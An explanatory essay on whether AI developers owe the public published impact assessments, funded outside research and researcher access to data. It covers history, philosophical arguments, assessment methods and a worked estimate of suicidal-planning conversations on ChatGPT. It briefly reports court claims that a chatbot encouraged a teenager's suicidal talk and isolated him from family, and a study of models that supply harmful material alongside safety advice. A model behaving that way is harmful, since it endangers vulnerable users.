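# Should AI developers publish impact assessments and fund outside research into their products' social effects?

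## What are AI developers being asked to do?

AI developers are companies that build artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most people encounter their products as chatbots like ChatGPT, which answer in ordinary language and which people use for homework, office work, medical questions and companionship. Products with so many users have social effects, meaning changes in areas such as jobs, health, learning, relationships, politics and the environment. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators want developers to take three measures to find out what those effects are and let other people check.

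1. Developers should publish impact assessments. An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a product affects, how, how badly and how often, and of what the company will do about it.
2. Developers should pay for ethics and social research. Some of this is in-house research, by the company's own staff. The rest is outside research, by people whom the company does not employ, whether or not it pays them.
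3. Developers should let independent academics study their proprietary models and usage data. A proprietary model is one whose inner workings the company keeps to itself. Usage data are the company's records of how people use the product, including conversations and account activity.

These measures produce different kinds of knowledge, and a company can do one well while refusing the others, so they are separate demands even though they can all be called "transparency".

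### A chatbot that teenagers use

Adam Raine was sixteen when he died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. According to court filings summarised by the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group that advised his family's lawyers, the chatbot became a confidant, mentioned suicide six times as often as he did and discouraged him from talking to his family. The filings present only one side's case, but the centre's broader point holds whoever wins. Outsiders know how those conversations developed only because his family looked for the records and then sued.

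A published impact assessment would have shown whether the company counted sixteen-year-olds among its users, whether it had considered that users might come to confide in a homework tool over several months, and what it planned to do if that happened. Nobody can reconstruct this from chat records, because they contain what the chatbot wrote but not the safeguards that managers considered and rejected.

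Social research can study how chatbots affect people's lives away from the screen. A transcript will rarely show whether a teenager is sleeping less or dropping friends, and it cannot show whether he would have been just as unhappy without the chatbot. To learn that, psychologists have to follow teenagers for months or years, including some who do not use chatbots, and this work needs funding. In-house researchers can change a feature for some users and compare them with the rest, but outside researchers are freer to ask questions that the company would rather avoid.

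With access to usage data, researchers could see how conversations go across many users and check whether the company's account of them is true. The Center for Humane Technology argues that researchers need real transcripts at a minimum. They would learn far more if they could follow an anonymous user from one session to the next, because some of the patterns in the Raine case emerged only over many sessions. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that researchers studying social media could at least collect what a platform showed on public profiles, whereas only the user and the company can see a chat.

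The substitutes for real conversations are poor. Volunteers can donate their chats, but people who are happy to share them may differ from people who aren't. Testers can also have one AI play a teenager and talk to another AI, but this tells them little until they have compared the imitation with a large set of real conversations, which they lack.

### Documents that resemble an impact assessment

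Developers already publish a good deal about their models, and some of it looks like an impact assessment from a distance.

A system card is the report that a developer issues with a new model, describing how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added. For example, it might give the share of test messages about self-harm that the chatbot handled properly. An impact assessment would also have to cover how many teenage users are likely to raise the subject, what happens to them afterwards, and what the company will change. A developer could include all of this in a system card, so a report's contents matter more than its label.

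Much of a typical system card consists of results from capability tests, which measure what a model can do under set conditions, such as solving a mathematics problem or finding a flaw in software. The tests don't measure whether anyone uses these abilities, or on whom.

In an audit, someone outside the company checks it against a stated standard, which may be a law, a promise or the company's own assessment. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, uses food safety regulation as his model. European Union law defines what "safe" means, sellers must meet that definition, and national authorities inspect and take samples. AI companies, by contrast, run their own tests, choose the method and decide which behaviour counts as harmful. Belli thinks this is still mostly true under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which he considers the two most meaningful laws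 on AI testing.

A report on social effects can have correct figures and still be marketing because of which outcomes it covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined claims that AI makes public services more productive. Most of the studies supporting those claims measured time or money saved and left out service quality, fairness and workers' wellbeing, according to Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. The institute criticized government communications and third-party analyses as well as companies' claims, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings*. By the same reasoning, a study of the teenagers' chatbot that counted finished homework and ignored loneliness would be marketing, whatever its title.

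### Developer and deployer

The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer uses it in a particular product or setting. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. If a firm sells schools a tutoring app that runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the developer and the firm is the deployer.

The division matters because the two companies know different things. The tutoring firm knows that its users are thirteen and what instructions it gave the model, while OpenAI knows how it trained the model and which weaknesses it found in testing. Most current demands fall on developers, since thousands of products can use the same model. But a developer cannot describe pupils it has never observed, and an assessment by either company alone will be incomplete.

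### Why prevalence is not effect

Prevalence is how often something occurs among users, while an effect is a change that the product caused. People often confuse the two in public debates about chatbots and children.

It is hard to establish even how many young people use chatbots for emotional support. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports survey data from Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about technology. Nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, and by age 13 nearly three-quarters had. Most said they turned to chatbots for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. By contrast, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 students surveyed in England used chatbots for that purpose, and nearly all of those also had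 help from friends, family or professionals.

These results may not conflict. A fourteen-year-old who complains to a chatbot after a bad day might well tick a box marked "lonely" and leave "mental health support" blank. The results also come from different countries and age groups. A company that reports a single prevalence figure has made choices about question wording, country and age, and readers need to know what they were.

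Neither survey shows how chatbots affect children. Chatterjee's report describes chatbot use as "tied to" mental health, which means only that the two are associated. Lonely children may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make children lonelier, or trouble at home may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. If a company searched its records and found that one in 200 teenage users had mentioned self-harm in the past month (an invented figure), it would know roughly how many teenagers its chatbot had to answer well. That would be useful, but the company still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had helped or harmed any of them.

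For that, the company needs to know what would have happened otherwise. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* defines impact evaluation as finding out whether, how far, how and why an intervention had its intended impacts. An earlier version, Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), tells evaluators to describe their comparison group clearly, because nobody can interpret the results otherwise. In the running example, a developer could switch off the chatbot's long-term memory for a random half of its teenage users and compare the two halves. Where an experiment would be wrong or impractical, researchers could compare similar schools that adopted the product at different times. The UK definition refers to intended impacts, but most of the effects that worry critics are unintended, so evaluators need to look for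 those specifically.

### Where the demands came from

The impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act became law on 1 January 1970 and was the first federal statute to use the approach, according to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in a US government sourcebook. A federal agency that proposed a major action with significant effects on the environment had to write a "detailed statement" first. The statement had to cover, among other things, the expected impact, unavoidable harm, alternatives, and the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity (U.S. Code, 2015). Later writers on AI liked that the agency had to do this work before it acted and that the public could read the result.

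The debate extended to AI in October 2016, when Crawford and Calo (2016) published *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* in *Nature*. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI, yet there were "no agreed methods" for assessing its sustained effects on human populations. They thought companies were fairly free to try out their systems on the public without sustained research into even the near-term results. Existing methods for building values into a design generally started from the assumption that the system would be built, so they gave little help in deciding whether to build it.

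Crawford and Calo instead wanted "social-systems analysis", a study of a technology's effects on everyone it touches, from conception through to regulation. One of their examples shows why testing the model alone is not enough. A program that predicted complications from pneumonia worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who went on to need further care. An analyst had to know this routine to understand the error. Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and corporations to put much more money into such work, an early form of the demand for paid research.

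Crawford also co-wrote the next major proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* proposed that a public agency assess its own automated systems, set up review by outside researchers, tell the public about both before acquiring a system, invite comments, and give people a way to challenge a bad assessment or a harmful use. Europe's data protection law already required assessments from companies as well as public bodies, but Reisman and colleagues observed that the public did not get to see them and that no outside researcher reviewed them. A company could therefore complete an assessment in full without the public learning anything from it, which is why the present demand emphasizes publication.

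All three measures already appear together in that 2018 document. Besides the self-assessment, Reisman and colleagues asked for outside researchers to be given access soon after deployment (six months was their example), with a public log of who had received it. They also warned that outside auditing could become "an unfunded tax" on researchers and affected communities, and suggested setting money aside to pay auditors. But they were addressing public agencies, which answer to voters, and discussed companies as suppliers to those agencies.

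Impact assessments soon extended to companies. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* reports that by 2021 Canada required its government agencies to complete a checklist version, and Facebook and Google had commissioned assessments of their products' effects on human rights. A bill in the US Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, would have required impact assessments from companies with large numbers of users. In July 2025, nearly nine years after publishing Crawford and Calo's article, *Nature* published another appeal, *Why evaluating the impact of AI needs to start now* (Hauser, Light and colleagues, 2025).

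### Who is asking now

Psychologists and public health specialists have become the most visible group. In February 2026 Fairplay (2026), an American charity that campaigns against technology companies' treatment of children, announced that it was joining a new AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The coalition, by then called the AI Psychological Research Coalition, held its first conference in October at the University of North Carolina. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) lists the seven areas in which participants called for urgent research: mental illness, thinking and learning, social life, emotion and identity, dependency, people's relation to information, and child development. The coalition says its literature review combines research with advocacy, and its backers include campaigners. This is no reason to dismiss the agenda, but the word "harms" in the coalition's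 original name shows that it had a view about the answer before the studies began.

Less partisan bodies have asked for similar things. At a workshop in January 2026, more than 30 experts recommended that impact assessments of all generative AI (systems that produce text or images), not only products sold for mental health, should cover mental health, including long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. The World Health Organization's account of the workshop, *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), also quotes a participant who wanted "independent investments" to test these effects. Unlike an environmental statement, which concerns a single project such as a dam or road, such an assessment would have to cover uses of a general-purpose chatbot that its makers never planned.

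Academics also ask developers for help because they cannot do the work alone. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* says they depend on industry for data, computing power and staff. Industry recruited nearly 70% of people with AI doctorates in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The paper calls for academics to have the resources and access to audit the most consequential commercial systems.

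Critics object most to companies' freedom to decide what to test, what to publish and whom to give access, and to change their minds later. Belli gives examples from social media. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. The Center for Humane Technology makes the same criticism of today's research partnerships with AI companies, which are one-off, temporary and usually depend on knowing someone inside the company. Researchers who need a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

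Specialists who test models for dangerous capabilities also face the question of what terms should govern their access. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome outside evaluators with access like that of employees. In September 2026, a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for the arrangement (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

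Some groups have given up on voluntary measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies. By contrast, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states and argues that many copy measures that failed on social media, such as age checks and outright bans. But Ambrose also lists transparency among the best approaches, alongside targeted safeguards and more control for parents.

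## Do developers owe the public an account of their products' social effects?

Studying and publishing their products' social effects could be a good idea for developers without being a duty. If it is a duty, a company that fails to do it wrongs somebody, even if no law requires it and the work costs money. The four main arguments for such a duty support different measures.

### Arguments for a duty

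The first argument starts from who has the evidence.

1. A product with millions of users may harm some of them in ways that no single user can notice.
2. Only the developer has the records that would reveal the harm.
3. Anyone who alone can find out, at reasonable cost, whether their own activity harms other people should find out and warn them.
4. So the developer should study its records and tell people what it finds.

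*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) defends a version of this argument. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must act in another person's interest. The paper focuses on harms that build up slowly as a person's relationship with a chatbot deepens. Users find these harms hard to see, but developers are well placed to monitor them. The paper argues that developers take on a duty of care by encouraging people to rely on their products, and that this duty includes investigating such harms. A company that never looked cannot plead ignorance, since "the not-knowing is itself the violation". The duty requires only reasonable inquiry. A company may legitimately know less if it designed its system to protect users' privacy, but it evades the duty if it designed the system to avoid knowing.

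The second premise is only partly true. Developers know a great deal that outsiders don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they know which data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how it scored on their own tests, though the report accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. But a developer's records cover only what people do with the product. Other effects are known to other people, such as employers who know whom they have stopped hiring and schools that know whose marks have fallen. The argument therefore shows that a developer should search its own records, but those records won't reveal everything its product does.

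A duty that comes from reliance also doesn't require publication, since a trustee has to inform the beneficiary but not the public. It doesn't cover an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator, because she never relied on the generator.

The second argument is that people who gain from a risk should bear its costs, including the cost of finding out how large the risk is. Developers gain from the risks their products create, so they should pay for the research. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives some support to the idea that the gains and the risks fall on different people. It describes a typical pattern in which an innovation's benefits are expected and immediate and go to particular people, while its harms are unexpected, delayed and shared by everyone.

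Users also benefit, and many of them pay nothing, which might be a reason for them to bear some of the cost, as they would if developers raised their prices. More importantly, the argument establishes who should pay for the research but not who should do it. Developers would fully meet their obligation if a government taxed them and gave the money to universities. If direct company funding biases research, that arrangement would be better.

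The third argument concerns consent.

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk unless they have agreed to it or have a fair way to object.
2. People can neither agree nor object to a risk that they know nothing about.
3. Developers expose people to serious risks and are able to inform them.
4. So developers should inform them.

The first premise is familiar from medical research, and some philosophers think it also applies to technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He judges such experiments by the principles that govern research on human subjects: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just.

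The comparison with medicine is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but the illustrator has no way to avoid living in a world with image generators, and if everyone affected had a veto, hardly any new technology would be introduced. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that nobody can opt out of public goods or public harms. For people like the illustrator, the premise has to rest on the chance to object. They need information to complain, sue, campaign or vote, and they will never see the terms users accept when they sign up. This is the best reason for telling the public as well as customers. It applies only to serious risks, though, so a developer would need to look briefly at a wide range of effects and then closely study the ones that seem bad.

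The fourth argument appeals to an existing standard, the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should respect human rights and must "know and show" that they do. They therefore need a process for finding out how they affect people's rights and for telling others what they have done about it. The principles describe this responsibility as going beyond national law and as separate from legal liability.

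Under this process, a company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on the findings, track whether the action worked and communicate the result. It should consult people who may be affected and repeat the assessment, for instance before a product launch or major policy change and periodically after that. Small companies can do this more simply than large ones, unless their effects are severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can put it right.

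The principles state a standard without defending it, so they offer no argument against someone who denies that companies have responsibilities beyond the law. They are also limited to human rights and don't cover social effects in general. Privacy, discrimination and children's health clearly fall within them, but it is less clear that loneliness or weaker essay writing does.

The principles also require less than many campaigners want. A company whose work poses severe risks should report formally on how it deals with them and give readers enough information to judge its response. But it need not publish the assessment, and it may protect legitimate commercial secrets. It can use its own experts or outside ones, so it doesn't have to fund academics or let them study its models. The principles recommend independent verification only as a way to make a report more credible.

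### Managers, owners and governments

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument against duties of this kind in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), an essay for the *New York Times*.

1. A manager works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the rules of society.
2. A manager who spends more on a social goal than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending other people's money, whether it belongs to owners, customers or workers.
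3. Taking people's money for public purposes is taxation, and only a government that answers to voters may do that.
4. So managers should not spend company money on social goals for their own sake.

On Friedman's view, a chief executive who pays for a study of chatbots and loneliness that doesn't benefit the company is taxing the shareholders. He added that executives are experts in running their companies but have no special knowledge of how to solve social problems.

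Friedman objected not only to corporate charity but also to a company cutting its own pollution further than the law or its own interest requires. His objection therefore seems to cover a developer that checks its own product for harm under the same conditions.

But Friedman also says that managers must obey "ethical custom" as well as the law, and that companies must compete "without deception or fraud". If a company tells parents its chatbot is good for children but deliberately avoids finding out whether that is true, it is at least close to deceiving them. Developers often make much broader claims. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that companies present the benefits of AI as shared by society, while their filings record the risks to their investors. If a company advertises its product's benefits to society,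 Friedman's rule gives it a reason to be honest about the harms. But a company could avoid this duty by making no such claims.

Friedman also had no objection to social spending that pays for itself, and a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to look for harm. That incentive seems to work for some harms and not others. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, companies' securities filings covered fewer than half of the incidents involving discrimination or privacy, and almost none of the harms to society at large, such as disinformation and surveillance. Such societal harms rarely give any individual a claim against the company. The filings are limited evidence, since companies write them for investors and may have studied a problem without mentioning it there. Still, it would be unwise to rely on companies' self-interest to produce an account of harms over which people can rarely sue.

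Friedman acknowledged that some owners want something other than profit, as the founders of a hospital might. OpenAI was still a non-profit when it announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019. When owners set up a company to serve a public mission, a manager who studies its social effects may be doing what they asked.

The underlying disagreement is about whether people have a claim not to be harmed before the law gives them one. Friedman starts from the profit that the law allows, so he sees any further spending as a tax on the owners. The UN principles start from the rights of the people affected, so they treat looking for harm as part of the cost of doing business. I see no neutral way to settle this, but Friedman's argument is directed at managers who act on their own initiative, so it gives no reason to oppose a law that requires every developer to publish. It does count against the idea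 that companies owe the public general social research that has little to do with their products.

The point about taxation also suggests that public bodies should fund and direct research on social effects. A company that chooses which effects to study decides for everyone which effects matter, and it has an interest in the answer. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, worried that money and expertise would gather on one side of a controversy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes one of his examples, in which findings by the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

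Khurana, a technology policy analyst who wrote about GPT-2 on the website Libertarianism.org, took the opposite view. OpenAI had held back the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. Khurana thought policymakers were too slow and knew too little about the technology to make such decisions, so researchers had to make them. But he also mentioned that Google had closed its AI ethics board a week after announcing it, which suggests that companies may not attend to these matters for long.

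The case for letting a public body choose the research questions is strong. The case for public funding is weaker, because taxpayers would cover the cost of risks from which developers profit. Developers would still need to share data, since a public body can't study conversations it can't see. They would also need to check their own products, just as carmakers have to test their brakes even though governments pay for research on road safety.

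### Effects that deployers and users cause

Developers can also object that they are the wrong people to ask. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the deployer chooses the setting while the user chooses what to type. If people are accountable only for effects they cause, the developer is accountable for few of the model's effects.

This objection is weak when the developer also deploys the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For products like the school tutoring app, which runs on another company's model, the United Nations principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it through a business relationship.

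- If the model itself tends to encourage pupils who talk about self-harm, the developer is causing or contributing to the harm. It should stop, and it should help to put right what has already happened.
- If the tutoring firm uses a sound model to rank pupils unfairly, and the developer did nothing to bring this about, the developer has only a direct link to the harm. It need not compensate the pupils, but it should use whatever influence it has over the firm. It could change its terms, for example, or threaten to withdraw the model.

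The principles also say that a company with too many business partners to examine them all should identify the areas where the risk is greatest and start there. A developer might therefore look closely at medical uses and products for children, and much less closely at tools that tidy up spreadsheets.

The objection is therefore a reason to divide the duty between developer and deployer. The developer should account for how the model behaves wherever people use it and for the riskiest kinds of use, and the deployer for what happens to its own pupils or patients.

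The objection removes part of the duty in two situations. The first is when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer has no usage data from those machines, so it can report how it tested the model but not what people do with it there. The second is when several developers' products contribute to the same effect. If companies hire fewer junior staff because several competing models can now do the work, no developer can say how many of those jobs its own model replaced. Each developer can still report which tasks people give its model, and labour economists can combine that with other evidence.

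### Effects that nobody can foresee

Collingridge's best-known idea might seem to make a duty to account for a product's social effects pointless. Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, the car's design would have been easy to alter in 1908, but nobody could have predicted its effects on air quality or on the way people live. Decades later those effects were plain, but economies had grown up around the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the reasoning as a formal dilemma.

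1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them as they appear.
2. If they try to predict, they fail because the predictions are unreliable.
3. If they wait and react, they fail because the technology has become too rigid.
4. So the attempt to control it fails either way.

If this were right, developers could have no duty to assess a product's impact accurately before release, because they could only guess at it, and little duty to assess it years later, because the findings would come too late to help.

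Collingridge still thought some control was possible. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct, to keep other options open and to go on monitoring a technology after it was established. He called the first of these "corrigibility". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it before it does much harm.

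Croy replies that this advice still depends on prediction. A company can't decide how much to spend on monitoring without some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there was anything to monitor. But Croy also thinks people know more than the dilemma implies. Few technologies are completely new, and someone assessing an electric car in 1990 could predict far more than someone assessing a petrol car in 1908.

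Experience since Collingridge wrote supports this more moderate view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, especially where a new technology does harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists already understand the pollutants a new factory emits, even if its machinery is unfamiliar. Risks have been harder to control when they depend on how people and institutions respond, and when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, both of which are true of general-purpose chatbots.

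This suggests that developers should forecast some effects and monitor others. They can estimate how much electricity and water a data centre will use before they build it, because engineers understand how it uses them. But they can't predict how many teenagers will come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, since that depends on the teenagers, their families and their other circumstances. For an effect like that, it may be fair to expect a developer to publish a list of its concerns before release and regular measurements afterwards.

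Measuring a product's social effects isn't enough if no one can act on the results. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* gives two reasons for treating a new technology as an experiment: people can learn from it by watching closely, and they can stop it if the effects turn out to be bad. A developer can alter a chatbot for all its users in a day, which makes the product far easier to correct than a road network. But schools that have redesigned their homework around it, or firms that have let staff go, can't undo those changes as quickly. It would therefore help if a developer decided and said before release, while change is still easy, which results would lead it to change or withdraw a feature.

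### Whether disclosure is worth much

Even if developers owe the public an account, publishing more information may be a poor way to give one. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued more generally that the real threat to trust is deception, not secrecy. People who know that everything they write will become public may write something bland or misleading, and readers given too much information can't tell which parts to believe. She also described how British schools and hospitals pursued published targets at the expense of their real work. For instance, a school could improve its exam results by choosing an easier exam board.

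Part of her evidence is shaky. She says that trust seems to have declined as openness has increased, but earlier in the same lectures she doubts that people trust institutions less than they used to. Her argument about checking doesn't depend on this evidence. She thinks people trust sensibly when they can trace a claim to its source and test it. Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot responds well to 99% of messages about self-harm (an invented figure). A parent who can't see the messages and doesn't know what the company counted as responding well has more information than before, but no better reason to trust the company.

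O'Neill's remedy is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions should explain their successes and failures to independent people who have the time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) propose something similar for AI companies in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. Where the evidence includes private data, an outside auditor could examine it and either confirm the company's claims or publish anonymous totals. They also explain that a company might hesitate to report its failures on its own because it may look worse than rivals that keep quiet about theirs.

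In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency and doubt that looking inside a system is enough to understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system and still couldn't say exactly where the fault lay. A system that changes every few weeks will also soon differ from what the company disclosed. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying the people and institutions around a system as well as its code. For the teenager with a chatbot, this means a researcher could learn more from his conversations, his school and his family than from the model's weights. Access to the model is more useful for working out why it gave a particular answer.

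None of this gives developers a reason to stay silent, but it does mean that a company can publish a long report every year and still fail to account for itself if nobody outside can test its contents. *Transparent to whom?* similarly concludes that no one can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. For social effects, that audience would have to include researchers who can check the evidence and people who know the settings in which the product is used. Ananny and Crawford add that exposure works only on those vulnerable to it. If a company can tolerate the embarrassment, even an accurate and well-checked report may change nothing unless someone has the power to make it act.

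## How is an impact assessment of an AI product made?

There is no agreed method. Researchers had proposed 38 by 2021, varying widely in topic and format, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024). But the work has a natural order. The assessor first establishes what the product is and how people use it, then finds out whom it affects and consults them. Next, the assessor lists the possible effects, measures them against a comparison, and judges how serious they are. The assessor then chooses remedies, publishes the results, and repeats much of this work after release.

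Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia's research laboratories wanted a report form that both engineers and lawyers could use. They drafted it with two compliance experts, who check that a company follows the law. They revised it over several rounds with 14 people who build AI and six more compliance experts, and stopped when participants raised no new problems. The finished form has sections on the system's use (including its data, testing and team), its risks, the measures against them, its benefits, and who is responsible for it. To test the form, the researchers filled it in for an app that helps people in meetings. Thirteen readers rated the result as more complete and broader in scope than a simpler report on the same app.

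Professionals liked the form, but the researchers did not check whether the completed report was accurate, for instance by comparing the risks it listed with what happened to people in meetings. Some of the readers may also have been judging their own work. The eight practitioners among them have the same listed ages, degrees and specialisms as eight people who helped design the form, although the paper elsewhere numbers them as new participants.

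### The product and its uses

The form describes a use by its purpose, the technical capability behind it, the setting, the user and the people it affects. "ChatGPT" is too broad to assess in this way, but "homework help for pupils aged 13 to 17" is narrow enough.

A company may assess the use it intended for a product and miss the uses that develop later. Adam Raine, for example, first used ChatGPT for homework and later talked to it about suicide. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* gives the older example of credit scores, which were originally meant to help financial institutions resell debt to one another and now also affect housing applications and insurance prices. An assessor should therefore start from records of what people do with the product, or with similar products if it is not yet on sale.

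### The people it affects

Users' parents, classmates and teachers are harder for a company to find than the users themselves, because they are not its customers. The compliance experts who worked with Bogucka and colleagues said that existing forms often left out people other than direct users, and the engineers found it hard to say how these people might be affected.

Companies often skip consultation altogether. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) studied 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company. The product teams completed the forms, and the paper leaves to future work the question of how to involve people who may have experienced the harms. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* warns that a company that does consult people can do so merely for show, or can draw attention to a vulnerable group in a way that helps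 someone exploit it.

In 2023 Data & Society, an American research institute, set up the *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* to try out better assessment methods. In one of the lab's pilot projects, community members tried to provoke bad answers from a chatbot meant for survivors of gender-based violence. A survivor might point out, for example, that an abusive partner could read the chat on her phone, a risk that an engineer checking the wording of the answers could easily overlook. For the teenagers' chatbot, a company could consult teenagers and school counsellors, then publish what they asked for and what it did about each request.

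### The possible effects

The most important criticism of impact assessments, also from researchers at Data & Society, is that they rarely measure harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compared assessments in several fields and found that assessors usually estimate an "impact" instead, a measurable stand-in for harm that somebody chose. For example, an environmental assessor estimates how much a project will pollute a river, while the harm is that people fall ill or can no longer swim there.

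The result of an assessment can depend on which measure stands in for the harm. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) gives the example of a hiring program. The impact might be that it makes more mistakes about women than about men, and the harm is that a woman unfairly loses out on a job. A company could equalise the two error rates and still turn women away unfairly, for example because the job description favours men. If the company picks the measure, it partly defines what counts as an impact.

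Metcalf and colleagues treat impacts as real things that stand in for harms. River pollution, for example, is a better stand-in for illness the more closely it tracks illness. They advise keeping impacts as close as possible to harms. In practice, the assessor should first list the harms, in words that the people affected would recognise, and only then look for something to measure.

An assessment needs to cover more than the product's errors, because products also do harm when they work as designed. Data & Society gives the example of facial recognition, which may lead police to arrest the wrong person if it misidentifies someone, but may also make people afraid to join a protest if it is accurate. One of the streaming company's features worked as intended but left out newcomers, because it compiled an artist's songs only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks.

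Bogucka and colleagues' form sorts risks by whether they come from the system's technical capability, people's interaction with it, or its wider effects on society. For the teenagers' chatbot, an assessor might list a wrong helpline number under capability and a boy who stops confiding in his friends under interaction. Wider effects might include a school cutting its counselling service because pupils have chatbots. Companies are most likely to leave out wider effects because engineers don't come across them while testing.

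### Measures and comparisons

Measuring what a chatbot writes is easier than measuring how it affects the reader. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update reduced by 65% the rate of replies about self-harm and suicide that fell short of the company's guidelines. This figure measures the replies rather than their effects on users, and even replies are hard to grade. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

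A single pass-or-fail score can also hide harm in a reply. In August 2026 the AI research group Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear together, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A model may urge a user to seek support and still supply the harmful material they wanted. That reply would pass a test that checked only for a helpline number, so assessors need to score the help and the harm separately.

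They also need a comparison, and the teams at the streaming company often had neither a baseline nor a threshold for acting. The simplest comparison is between the periods before and after a product appeared, but it can be badly misleading. According to SAMHSA (2025), the US agency that runs the national survey on drug use and mental health, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had seriously thought about suicide in the past year fell from 12.9% in 2021 to 10.1% in 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. MindSite News' *Suicidal Thinking Is Falling Among Teens And Youth, New Federal Report Shows* (2025) reports that the share of adults who had made a suicide plan rose from 1.4% to 1.8% over the same years. An analyst who relied on this comparison alone could conclude, without good evidence, that chatbots protect teenagers and harm adults.

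### A worked example: suicidal planning on ChatGPT

In the same October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The post doesn't include the number of users. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put it at more than 800 million a week, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), and OpenAI (2025) gives the same figure on the page for the event where he spoke. So the number of people is at least roughly

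800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week.

OpenAI's percentage for ChatGPT users can't be compared directly with the rate in the general population, because it covers a week and the national figure covers a year. *About Suicide Prevention*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, estimates that 4.6 million American adults planned a suicide attempt in 2024. That is the 1.8% mentioned above, twelve times OpenAI's percentage. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how often the same people reappear from week to week.

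- If the same users showed these signs every week, the share over a year would be 0.15%, far below the American figure.
- If different users showed them each week, the share over a year would be 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%, more than four times the American figure. (This assumes that the total number of users stays the same.)

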